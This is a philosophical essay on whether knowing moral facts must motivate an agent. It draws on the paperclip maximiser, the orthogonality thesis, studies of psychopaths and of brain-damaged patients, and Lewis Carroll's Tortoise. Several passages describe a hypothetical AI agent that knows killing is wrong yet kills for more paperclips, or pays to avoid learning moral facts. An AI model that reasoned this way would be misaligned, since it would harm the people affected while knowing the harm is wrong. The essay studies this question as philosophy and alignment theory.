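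Pearce might say that the woman relies on what other people tell her, or on other kinds of suffering she has felt, and that an agent with no feelings could not get so far. One participant in the discussion wondered whether an agent that could not tell that pain hurts could work out that hurting people is wrong. That question concerns how an agent comes to know moral facts. Even if a reliable oracle told the agent that burning people is wrong and that being burned is dreadful for them, we would still have to explain why the agent should mind.

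Even an agent that contained the feeling might not act on it. Another participant pointed out that if an agent predicts people by running models of them so detailed that the models suffer, there is agony somewhere inside the agent. But the suffering would affect what the agent does only if the part that suffers influenced the part that plans. A third participant thought that such an agent might even understand that inflicting suffering is wrong, but would no more change course because of it than a thrown rock would because of a moral slogan painted on it.

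### The paperclip maximiser as an existence argument

The earlier example of the paperclip agent can be read as an argument that such a mind is possible. Yudkowsky described how to build one. Its designers give it an accurate model of which actions lead to which states of the world, and a way to count the paperclips in each state. They then connect the calculation to its limbs, so that it always performs the action with the highest expected count. The design includes no pleasure, no pain and no wish to have reasonable desires. Anyone who thinks this agent is impossible must say which part of the construction would fail. A highly intelligent machine could surely estimate how many paperclips an action would yield, and it is hard to see what would stop the designers from connecting the estimate to a motor.

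In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, lists what would follow if no highly capable agent could have some goal G, such as maximising paperclips. No designer could build an effective paperclip maximiser, however intelligent or motivated the designer was. We would fail even if a truthful and powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless we designed one, and gave us a million years to do it. No human society could devote itself effectively to making paperclips, even if its members badly wanted to. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and thinks the one about human society contradicts everything we know about people. He does exclude a few goals from his argument, such as wanting to be less intelligent, or goals so complicated that consulting them would cripple the agent.

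Pearce accepted that machines could turn cows and humans into paperclips without any insight into what they were doing, but he denied that these machines would understand suffering. The existence argument works against him, or any internalist, only if the maximiser also knows moral facts, and in the simplest version it has no incentive to learn them. It needs to know what people *call* wrong to predict their behaviour, but that is a fact about people rather than a moral fact.

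Suppose an agent wants only paperclips, and somebody offers it a thousand of them for each correct answer to a moral question. The agent now has a reason to investigate moral questions, and it will do so as diligently as it would investigate prime numbers for the same prize. If any careful reasoner can find the moral facts, the agent will find them. It will collect its thousand clips for answering that killing is wrong and then kill if killing yields more clips. An internalist has to say that the agent cannot really believe its own answer. But the agent reached the answer by good reasoning, has evidence for it, and would bet its clips on it. Unless the internalist can point to something else that is missing, she seems to be withholding the word "belief" only because the answer doesn't motivate the agent.

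Some internalists would accept this and say that moral judgments are not ordinary beliefs. On their view, to judge killing wrong is partly to be against it, so the agent knows all the facts but makes no moral judgment. This view is hard to combine with the realism that our puzzle assumes, because it leaves no moral fact that the agent has failed to believe.

The argument therefore gives us good grounds to think that a mind could know a moral fact without being moved by it, but it does not show that such a mind would be rational. Engineers could also build a machine that commits the gambler's fallacy, expecting a coin to land tails because it has just landed heads five times, but that would not make the inference rational. Yudkowsky holds that some moral judgments are true and that a universe of happiness is better than a universe of paperclips, and denies only that every mind which knows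 this must care.

### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. He compares intelligence and goals to perpendicular axes on a graph, where each point is a possible agent. An artificial agent could be brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis as a warning that engineers who train a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning have no guarantee that it will aim at human welfare or "the objective moral good".

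Hume's theory of motivation supports the orthogonality thesis. If beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, then no belief could by itself give an intelligent agent a new goal. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A moral belief might motivate an agent by itself and still be outweighed by a much stronger standing desire. A highly intelligent agent might not acquire the motivating beliefs. Or engineers might build a powerful system so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

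Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to require more. His example comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way except when they fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, though he knows the agony will hurt just as much when it comes. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be excellent at planning.

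Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis need not be undermined even if there are objective moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp, and even if anyone who fully grasps them is necessarily moved to act on them. He says an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality but lack some other faculty that full rationality or full moral understanding requires.

This remark makes the thesis easier to defend, but it also limits how much the thesis supports a Humean view. A Kantian can accept that a superb planner might want only paperclips and add that such an agent is defective in reason. Bostrom is asking what powerful systems might do, and whether we call them irrational makes little difference to that question.

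Other philosophers think intelligence in a fuller sense would change an agent's goals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a superintelligent agent would by definition surpass us in every important domain, including ethics. They reasoned that it would therefore think about its goals as well as how to achieve them, and saw no good reason to suppose it would fail to realise that it should not kill everyone to win at the board game Go.

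The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the thesis in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its goals, but asks what standard it would use to judge them. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep the one it has. Häggström imagines an exception in which a more powerful agent threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the new goal, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser then rewrites its own goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

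Müller and Cannon would object that the agent should use a better standard than paperclips. Häggström accepts that there might be one, and sets out what would have to be true for it to change every sufficiently intelligent agent:

- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is. Häggström calls this cognitivism, though most philosophers use that word for the view that moral statements can be true or false.
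- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality will act on it. This is much stronger than ordinary internalism, which promises only some motive.

Häggström calls the combination a tall order, doubts that it holds, and points out that philosophers dispute every part of it. He also admits that his own reasoning is somewhat circular. When a colleague asked why the paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its fixation and see that ecosystems matter more, he had answered that an agent that did so would never have been a true paperclip maximiser. That answer assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which his critics deny.

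We have already granted that murder is wrong and that the poisoner knows it, so the argument depends entirely on Häggström's last condition, that understanding a moral fact moves every mind to act on it. That is far from obvious, since a moral realist can firmly believe in moral facts and still expect some people to ignore them.

### Learning what one wants

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, challenges a different assumption, that an intelligent agent starts with a definite final goal. He points out that even "maximise paperclips" is vague. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, which could never hold paper. It also leaves open whether anything counts as a paperclip once the agent has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more clips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so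 the agent will have to learn what its goal is.

People do seem to learn what they want. When Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, we think he has changed what he values, and for the better. But what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma makes learning a final goal look impossible at first. If an agent revises its goal because the goal fails to meet some standard, then that standard was its real goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, it has not learned anything. One could say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it, but "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists in is hardly different from choosing an end.

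Petersen's solution is that an agent fills in a vague goal by looking for the version that best fits everything else it believes and wants. A maximiser doing this would consider what its designers were after and probably conclude that they wanted useful paperclips. It would notice that the designers had inherited many of their aims from other people, and that no sharp line separates one set of aims from the next. It would end up looking for a coherent way to satisfy everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is very close to ethical reasoning.

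He gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent agents would automatically be ethical, because the argument depends on many steps. He also concedes that the argument might not apply to an agent with a simple goal. If engineers could specify a paperclip down to the alloy and dimensions, the agent would have nothing to work out about its goal.

Petersen is right that the line between ends and means is often blurry, including for the poisoner. She may never have asked herself why she wants to own the firm. If she wants her colleagues' respect or an end to quarrels, thinking it through might turn her against the murder. But it might also confirm that she wants control and dislikes sharing it. Petersen's argument is weakest where the agent moves from learning what others wanted to wanting it too. A lawyer can work out what an ambiguous will was meant to do and then help a client defeat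 that intention. The designers' wishes are evidence of what they meant by "paperclip", but an agent with a vague goal could also interpret it in whatever way makes it easiest to achieve.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis fails for existing AI systems. He starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which of countless possible consequences are worth considering. No physical computer could evaluate them all, so a realistic utility function is impossible to compute, and an intelligent system needs some sense of what is relevant. Heylighen thinks language models acquire this sense from human writing and absorb human values along with it, so their intelligence and values are not independent.

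This counts against an agent that calculates every consequence exactly, but an agent can pursue paperclips with rough estimates, as the manager of a paperclip factory does. Which facts are relevant also depends on the agent's goal, in this case making paperclips. A swindler understands very well what matters to his victims and uses that understanding to rob them. Heylighen ends by saying that the real challenge is to ensure that language models apply the ethical values they have learned, which would not be a challenge if learning those values were enough to make the models apply them.

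Philosophers who ask what it would take for an AI system to have a morality of its own often distinguish understanding what is right from intending to do it. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, requires both the ability to derive moral principles and the intention to do what is right according to them. On this view, a system could derive the correct principles without intending to follow them.

### Evidence from people

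Human amoralists, if they exist, are enough to refute internalism without imaginary machines. Psychopaths are the usual candidates. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 offenders who were not psychopaths and 35 healthy volunteers. In some dilemmas the only way to save several people was to harm one person with one's own hands, and in others the harm was less direct. All three groups judged direct physical harm less permissible, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched that of the other two groups.

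The title claims more than the experiment can support. With only 14 psychopaths, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference. Ordinary people disagree about dilemmas of this kind, so agreeing with the average answer is a poor test of whether someone knows that murder is wrong. The researchers measured judgments, so the "don't care" part rests on what we know about psychopaths in general.

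An internalist can also say that psychopaths use moral words in inverted commas. When they call an act wrong, they mean only that other people call it wrong, as an atheist might tell you what is sinful. An experiment by James Blair (1995) gave this reply some support. He compared 10 psychopaths with 10 other offenders and found that the psychopaths failed to distinguish moral wrongs, like hitting someone, from breaches of convention, like talking in class. They treated both as wrong even if the authorities allowed them. But they may have been trying to look reformed. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) made this harder by telling 109 prisoners how many of the listed acts were moral violations, so that they could not simply condemn everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the prisoners sorted the acts. This suggests that psychopaths can identify moral wrongs,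 though someone who knows only what others call wrong could pass the same test.

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex are better evidence against the inverted-commas reply, because most of them were injured as adults, after they had learned moral language normally. This region, behind the forehead, helps connect emotion to decisions. In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements*, Koenigs, Young, Adolphs and colleagues (2007) gave 50 scenarios to six such patients, 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. In the most wrenching scenarios, such as smothering a baby whose crying would give away a group in hiding, the six were more willing than the others to approve of harming one person to save several. Their judgments in the remaining scenarios were much like everyone else's.

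Adina Roskies had already argued in 2003 that patients like these are counterexamples to internalism. They can say what one ought to do, but they often behave badly, and disturbing pictures do not produce the change in skin conductance that normally accompanies emotion. Roskies takes this as a sign that their moral judgments do not motivate them. Her critics answer that the missing skin response does not prove that the patients lack any motive. They add that the patients were mostly judging hypothetical cases, whereas internalism concerns what a person thinks she should do now.

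The patients' trouble also extends beyond morality. In gambling experiments, many keep drawing from card decks that lose them money, even after working out which decks are bad. This fits a more cautious form of internalism, which says only that moral judgments move people *insofar as they are rational*. Defenders of that view can accept that the patients judge sincerely and feel nothing, and attribute this to the patients' general failure to act on their own conclusions. But these defenders then need an independent account of why a rational person would be moved. A psychopath who plans well and calmly pursues what he wants would be harder for them to explain.

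Among people without brain damage or psychopathy, knowing more about ethics seems to have surprisingly little effect on behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields about matters such as voting, giving to charity and keeping in touch with their mothers, and checked some of the answers against records. The sharpest contrast concerned meat. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten some at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other fields, differences small enough to be due to chance.

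Instruction can change behaviour, at least for a while. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the students who discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. In campus dining records, the share of the meat group's purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while the other group's share stayed at 52%. The class included a vivid film about factory farms, so the students may have responded to the suffering they saw as much as to any moral conclusion they drew.

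An ethicist who thinks eating meat is wrong but orders steak is more like the second poisoner, who acts against her own conclusion, than like an amoralist. She may have hesitated over the menu or felt guilty while eating, but we cannot learn whether she did from a survey of what people had for dinner.

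## Values that include doing what is right

An ethicist who concludes that eating meat is wrong and then orders steak may be defeating one of her own aims. If she wants to do whatever morality requires, ordering the steak is like buying cigarettes while trying to quit smoking. The 2013 commenter made an exception for such people, whose values already include something like following the instructions found in moral facts, and hardly anyone disputes it. Worsnip argues in *Immorality and Irrationality* that people can act very immorally without being incoherent, but he accepts that someone who aims to comply with morality, and correctly sees what it requires of her, is irrational if she does not comply.

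How much the exception covers depends on what it takes to have such a value, and the word "value" is ambiguous.

### Valuing as desiring and valuing as judging good

If valuing something is desiring it, an agent can learn that something is good without coming to value it. The paperclip agent learned that killing is wrong and still wanted only paperclips. But if valuing something is judging it good, anyone who learns that something is good already values it. An agent that learns how bad it is for people to be killed would then disvalue their deaths. Killing them would bring about a situation it disvalues, which is instrumentally irrational by the commenter's own definition. In that case, pragmatist would win the argument because of how "valuing" was defined.

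In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) gives two examples of desiring something without valuing it. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Watson holds that they want the violence in spite of themselves and see no good in it at all, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh.

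Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make for a good and defensible life. Together with her beliefs about the facts, these values lead her to conclusions about what to do, all things considered, but something else may actually move her to act. Watson traces this picture to Plato and contrasts it with Hume's. In expected utility terms, reason supplies only the probabilities for Hume, while for Plato it also determines how much each outcome is worth.

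Even feeling guilty about neglecting something does not show that a person values it. Watson describes a person whose upbringing has left him with an aversion to divorce that persists even though he sees no justification for staying married. He may still call divorce wicked and feel guilty about it, but his aversion comes from habit, not from his present judgment. The pang of guilt the poisoner feels as she measures out the dose could also come from habit.

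Watson's account does not prove pragmatist right, however. He thinks that valuing something is partly wanting it, and that if a supposed evaluation never inclined a person to act, we would have grounds to deny that she held it. The paperclip agent is never inclined to spare anyone, so in Watson's sense it does not value people's lives, even if it knows that killing is wrong. The same is true of the poisoner who rejects morality as a guide to life. She knows that murder is wrong much as she knows that it is illegal, and she would not mention either fact if we asked her what makes a life good.

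The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks this literature exaggerates the difference between the two attitudes. In *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012), he suggests that desiring something, valuing it and believing it good are all largely a matter of being disposed to make certain choices, have certain feelings, regret some things and celebrate others. Roughly the same dispositions make all three descriptions true of a person, so the three rarely diverge much. That is plausible for most people most of the time. The paperclip agent gives correct answers about killing but has none of the regrets, so on this view there may be no clear answer to whether it believes that killing is bad.

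David Lewis took a middle position in a contribution to a 1989 symposium, reprinted as *Dispositional theories of value* (1999). He held that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who craves his next high may wish that he wanted a clear head instead, in which case he values the clear head. Lewis defined a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, by which he meant imagining the thing as fully as we can. He saw that this made values depend on our psychology to a degree that "comes too close for comfort".

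On Lewis's account, someone can learn that a thing is a value and still not desire it, because she has learned how we would respond in conditions that may not hold. The paperclip agent may not even be one of the "we" in the definition. Watson had already raised a problem for a similar view, Harry Frankfurt's, on which people identify with a desire by wanting it to be the one that moves them. Watson asked why a desire about one's desires, which is itself just another desire, should have any special standing when desires conflict. If an agent wants to want to do right, but wants clips more, it can ignore the higher desire as easily as any other weak one.

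Michael Smith argued in *Valuing: Desiring or Believing?* (1992) that valuing something is a kind of belief, roughly the belief that one would desire it if one were fully rational. This explains why it seems irrational to value something without desiring it, since such a person fails to desire what she herself thinks reason favours. Holton objected that the account fails for the Muggletonians, an English sect founded in the seventeenth century, who held that the path of reason leads to evil. They believed that they would blaspheme against God if they were fully rational, but they did not value blasphemy. Smith and John Bigelow replied that Holton had interpreted Smith too rationalistically. More recently, Smith has allowed that ordinary moral thinking may be more varied than he once assumed.

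A paperclip agent could accept Smith's definition and still not value sparing people, if it believed that full rationality would leave it wanting only clips. To show that the agent is irrational, we would have to show that this belief is false, and the fact that killing is wrong is not enough to do that. Lewis also proved a theorem that raises a problem for one way of tying desire to belief about what is good. We can set the psychology aside for now and stipulate that an agent gives moral facts some weight in its choices.

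### What the agent would pay to know

Suppose the paperclip agent's utility function now subtracts *k* for doing wrong. Once the agent knows that killing is wrong, act A is worth 100 − *k* to it, while the harmless act B is still worth 60. It therefore switches to B if *k* is greater than 40.

If k is only 30, the agent minds doing wrong, knows that killing is wrong, and kills without making any mistake by the standard of expected utility. So the exception that everyone accepts must be stated carefully. In Worsnip's example, someone has made complying with morality her end, as the man in the burning hotel has made staying alive his. If she instead gives morality only some weight, as a person may do with punctuality, instrumental rationality requires her to give it exactly that much.

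The agent may also be unsure whether killing is wrong. If it is confident to degree *p* that it is, the expected utility of A is

(1 − p) × 100 + p × (100 − k) = 100 − pk

so the agent chooses B when pk is greater than 40. With k = 100 and p = 0.2, A is worth 80 and the agent kills. Now imagine that before choosing it can consult an oracle that knows whether killing is wrong. There is a 20% chance that the oracle will say yes, in which case the agent will choose B and get 60. There is an 80% chance that it will say no, in which case the agent will choose A and get 100. Its prospects rise to 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 100 = 92, so it would pay up to 12 clips for the answer.

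| Confidence that killing is wrong (p) | Penalty for wrongdoing (k) | Choice without the oracle | Expected utility without it | Expected utility with it | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | A | 80 | 92 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 100 | either | 60 | 84 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 100 | B | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 | B | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 30 | A | 94 | 94 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | A | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The agent would give up the most to consult the oracle when it is indifferent between the two acts. If it would otherwise choose A, the oracle's answer might prevent a wrongful killing. If it would otherwise choose B, it might learn that A isn't wrong and gain 40 clips by switching. An agent whose k is 30 would give up nothing, although it cares about doing right, because it would choose A whatever the oracle said.

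The agent has this interest in moral knowledge only if it minds wrongdoing itself. Suppose it minds only the guilt of *knowingly* doing wrong, so that it loses 100 if it kills while certain that killing is wrong, and nothing otherwise. Without the oracle, it chooses A and gets all 100 clips without guilt. With the oracle, it can expect only 92, because it might learn that killing is wrong and choose B instead. It would therefore give up as many as 8 clips to avoid finding out. This does not contradict Good's proof that free evidence never has negative value, because the proof assumes that learning something does not in itself make any outcome worse. People who would rather not hear how their meat was raised may have a utility function like this, and they can be instrumentally rational in avoiding the subject.

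How much agents would give up for moral information also shows differences that their choices may not. In the first and last rows of the table, one agent doubts that killing is wrong but would mind very much if it were, while the other is certain that it is wrong but minds only a little. Both give A an expected utility of 80 and choose it, but the doubtful agent would give up 12 clips to learn the truth and the certain one would give up none.

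It is hard to treat a moral judgment as simply a desire. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out in *Metaethical Implications* that how certain a person is that an act is wrong can vary separately from how important they think it is. A desire has only one strength, which cannot measure both. Smith made the same objection and considered whether the judgment could instead be a desire to have a desire, with the strength of the first measuring certainty and the strength of the second measuring importance. Tresan (2003), in *Commentary on Michael Smith's "Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation"*, thinks that people who identify moral judgments with desires may have resources that Smith did not take seriously enough, though he is not sure that they can succeed in the end.

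### Wanting to do what is right, whatever it is

The penalty k applies to every wrong act, including those the agent does not yet know to be wrong. An agent with this penalty wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, which philosophers call wanting what is right *de dicto*. An agent can also want particular things that are in fact right, such as keeping a promise to a friend or sparing an animal pain, without thinking of them as right. This is called wanting what is right *de re*.

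An agent with a *de re* concern for human life might subtract 50 for each killing. It would then choose B even before learning any ethics, since A would be worth only 50. But if it later learned that breaking promises is also wrong, it would still break them whenever that yielded more clips, because nothing in its utility function concerns promises. An agent that wants to avoid wrongdoing *de dicto* would have a motive to stop as soon as it learned this.

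The exception that everyone accepts therefore covers only *de dicto* concern, as Worsnip notes. People can be kind, honest and fair without having an end that commits them to acting on the next moral fact they learn. Some philosophers think that every judgment about what one ought to do involves having such an end, but that is a substantial claim about judgment, and the exception does not depend on it.

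Philippa Foot thought *de re* concern might be all that morality needs. In 1972 she asked what was wrong with thinking of moral people as those who simply love liberty, justice and truth. She pointed out that the people of Leningrad defended their city through years of siege, untroubled that only a devotion they happened to share kept the Germans out. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Smith replied that love of justice differs from love of Leningrad. A Leningrader can cheerfully accept that he would have loved Berlin if he had grown up there, and he doesn't think Berliners are mistaken. But people who fight for justice think it deserves their devotion, and that they could be wrong about this. Smith thought that if we came to see our concern for justice as a mere product of upbringing, we could still dislike people who lack it, but we could no longer make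 sense of disapproving of them.

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith attacked *de dicto* concern too, which this reply might seem to favour because someone who wants to do whatever is right is always open to correction. Suppose I intend to vote for one party and you convince me that I ought to vote for its rival. If I am a good and strong-willed person, I will now want to vote for the rival. An internalist can say that this new motive came with my new judgment. Smith argued that an externalist must say that I wanted all along to do whatever is right, and that my wish to vote for the rival derives from that desire.

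Smith found that picture of good people repellent. He thought good people care about honesty, about their children and friends, and about people getting what they deserve, and value these things for their own sake. If they wanted only to do the right thing, and helped their children because that happened to be right, they would have what he called a fetish. He compared such people to a man in an example by Bernard Williams who can save only one of several drowning people and chooses his wife. She might hope that he was moved by the thought that she was his wife, and not by the further thought that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife.

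Sigrún Svavarsdóttir answered in *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999) that a wish to be moral can lead a person to care about something new as more than a means to being moral. A woman might start visiting a lonely neighbour because she thinks she ought to, and a few months later visit him because she is fond of him. Her wish to be moral explains how her concern for him began, but she now cares about him for his own sake. If this is how good people change, an externalist can explain why their motives follow their moral judgments without implying that they are fetishists.

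Zoë Johnson King's *Accidentally Doing the Right Thing* (2020) goes further, arguing that people deserve moral credit for doing right only if they do it deliberately, which requires some concern for rightness as such. A man who takes the coast road because he likes the sea, not knowing that it is also the quickest way home, gets home quickly by accident. Similarly, on this view, someone who is moved by exactly the features that make an act right, without knowing that they do, does the right thing by accident. Defenders of *de re* concern reply that a boy who helps a runaway slave out of sympathy, while believing that he is doing wrong, deserves a good deal of credit. Worsnip also credits Johnson King with showing that we can say both that an act's being required is a reason to do it and that the reason lies in whatever makes it required.

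Smith's objection is much weaker if a person can have both kinds of concern. A father can love his children and also want to do right by them, and wanting to do right may matter most when he is too tired or angry to feel much love. It also matters when he learns that something he has always done to them is wrong. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, rejected Smith's larger conclusion that anyone who believes she is morally required to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational.

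A fetish is a defect of character but need not be a defect of reason. Someone who wants to do right *de dicto* still defeats her own end if she ignores a moral fact she knows. If Smith's objection is right, though, that desire cannot explain why good people act on moral facts, because they do not have it.

### Choosing when one is unsure what is right

Weatherson (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty and Desire as Belief*, holds that good people adjust their actions to uncertainty about physical facts, but not to uncertainty about moral facts. A good driver slows down near a school because a child might run into the road. On Weatherson's view, being good does not also require her to hedge against the chance that a moral theory she rejects is true. This fits the view that good people care about children and not about rightness as such.

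Other philosophers treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike and recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness:

EC(a) = Σ P(T) × C(a,T)

Here *T* is a moral theory, P(T) is the agent's confidence that it is true, and C(a,T) is how choiceworthy act *a* is according to *T*. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) illustrates the rule with a lottery winner who wants to give money away. She is 40% confident in an impartial theory under which giving to a malaria charity has a choiceworthiness of 1,000 and giving to her family has 10. She is 60% confident in a theory of special obligations under which the charity has 40 and her family 60.

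- Malaria charity: 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424
- Family: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40

She should therefore give to the charity, although she thinks the theory that favours her family is more likely to be true. Under this rule, the right choice also depends on how much is at stake, just as it makes sense to wear a seatbelt on a drive that will probably be safe.

But it is unclear where the numbers come from. Nothing in the theory of special obligations fixes its scale, so we could multiply its scores by 100 without changing what it implies about any choice. The charity would then score 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 4,000 = 2,800 and the family 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6,000 = 3,604, so she should give to her family. Some moral views, such as the Ten Commandments, provide no numbers. A theory that treats some choice as enormously important can also determine what a person should do even if she is almost certain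 that the theory is false, an effect known as swamping.

Makins blames all these difficulties on a single feature of the rule. It takes its values from moral theories, whereas decision theory normally takes them from the agent. Supporters of the rule say that it is meant for morally conscientious agents, who prefer doing right to doing wrong and are indifferent between right acts. Makins replies that real people also care about other things, and that instrumental rationality does not forbid them to. He proposes that we stop asking how much value a theory assigns to an act and ask how much the agent desires the act, supposing that the theory is true:

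ED(a) = Σ P(T) × d(a|T)

The term d(a|T) is how strongly the agent would want to do a if she supposed theory T true, after weighing what the theory recommends against self-interest and anything else she cares about. All the values measure one person's desires, so she doesn't need to convert between the scales of different theories. For example, she can suppose that lying is simply forbidden and consider how much she would then want to tell a friend that his singing is terrible. A demanding theory will outweigh her other concerns only if she would care enormously about its demands if she supposed it true.

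The proposal works well for people who know how much they care about morality. It offers less to a thoroughly conscientious person, who wants her desires to match whatever is really at stake. If she asks how strongly she ought to want to avoid lying on one theory, compared with letting people die on another, Makins can tell her only to consult her desires, which may be what she is unsure about.

Makins also considers an objection from internalism. Swamping would return if moral judgments necessarily motivated people strongly enough to overrule every other desire, as J. L. Mackie took Plato to believe. It would not return under a weaker internalism, on which moral judgments provide only some motive. In the paperclip example, the weaker view would guarantee that k is greater than zero, but not greater than 40.

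The calculation with k already has the form that Makins recommends. The agent's desire for A has a strength of 100 − k on the supposition that killing is wrong and 100 on the supposition that it is not, so the penalty k is the difference between the two strengths.

For an agent that desires nothing differently on that supposition, k is zero, and the expected desirability of A is

p × 100 + (1 − p) × 100 = 100

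whatever p may be. The agent's confidence that killing is wrong cancels out, so it chooses A at p = 0.2, at p = 0.9 and at p = 1. The rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness could recommend B instead, if one of the theories made the killing bad enough, but only to an agent that already wanted to do what is right. Makins accepts the consequence. He holds that a person who is less moved by moral considerations than others is not incoherent, however much we may criticise her morally. He leaves open whether she is irrational in some other sense, such as failing to respond to the reasons she has.

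## Whether a rule can bind an agent that does not value following it

An agent that assigns no penalty to wrongdoing can know moral facts and give them no weight. The 2013 commenter saw no inconsistency in this and took a similar view of norms about belief. One might generalise that a norm binds an agent only if the agent values following it or if following it serves something else the agent values.

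But instrumental rationality is also a norm, one that requires agents to take the means to their ends. If the generalisation is right, an agent that doesn't value taking the means to its ends may ignore this norm as freely as the poisoner ignores morality. A paperclip maximiser could then want clips, have the wire and know how to bend it, yet do nothing and not be at fault. The reply that every agent does value taking the means to its ends fails, as an old puzzle about belief shows.

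### Achilles and the Tortoise

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagined a conversation after the famous race. Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back when the Tortoise has him write down part of a proof by Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
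- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant one more sentence:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C as soon as Achilles writes it in the notebook, but still does not accept Z. When Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C, the Tortoise replies that someone might fail to see that too, so Achilles writes it down as D. Achilles says that if the Tortoise still refused to accept Z, Logic would "take you by the throat". The Tortoise answers, "Whatever Logic is good enough to tell me is worth writing down," and Achilles has to add E. Months later he is still writing, and by the Tortoise's count they have reached step one thousand and one.

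Achilles goes wrong at C. A and B already entail Z, so C doesn't strengthen the argument, though it might help a reader who had missed the connection. The Tortoise lacks a readiness to move from A and B to Z, and another sentence cannot supply it, because the Tortoise would then have to move from a longer list to Z. So a rule of inference cannot function as one more premise. Engel (2004), in *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise*, describes a common way of putting this, which goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. To know a rule of inference is to know how to do something, and a person can memorise a swimming manual and still be unable to swim.

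Logic alone also does not determine what a person should believe. If the Tortoise had measured the triangle and found one side longer, it might have done better to give up B than to accept Z. C is a claim about triangles, while the claim that anyone who believes A and B should also believe Z is about believers, and it needs an exception for people who have good grounds to doubt a premise.

### A woman who misses her ferry

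According to *Constructivism and particularism*, the lesson of the fable carries straight over to practical reasoning, because it concerns the norms of reasoning in general. Imagine a woman, Nora, sitting in a harbour café:

- (A) She intends to catch the last ferry, and wants this more than anything else she could do tonight.
- (B) She knows that she will catch it only if she leaves now.

She doesn't leave. Nothing is holding her in the chair, and she hasn't changed her mind about the ferry. Suppose we try to help by giving her another desire:

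- (C) She wants to take the means to her ends.

Nora now has two ends that she can achieve only by leaving. But her problem all along was that she doesn't take the known means to her ends. If she wouldn't get up for the ferry, we have no reason to expect her to get up for C. Giving her a further desire to act on C wouldn't help either, for the same reason.

The same problem arises with utility. Suppose leaving is worth 100 to Nora and staying is worth 20, yet she stays. If we add a bonus of 50 for choosing whichever act was originally worth more, leaving is worth 150. But nothing in the formula explains why a lead of 130 should make her leave when a lead of 80 did not. Giving her the belief that she *ought* to take the means to her ends doesn't help either, unless she already acts on beliefs of that kind.

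The rule of instrumental rationality cannot get its authority from the value people place on efficiency. Suppose the rule binds Nora because she has desire C and would frustrate it by staying. Frustrating a desire is a fault only if she ought to take the means to her ends, and that is the rule we were trying to explain. So the generalisation cannot be right about this rule, which either binds agents whether or not they value following it or doesn't bind them at all.

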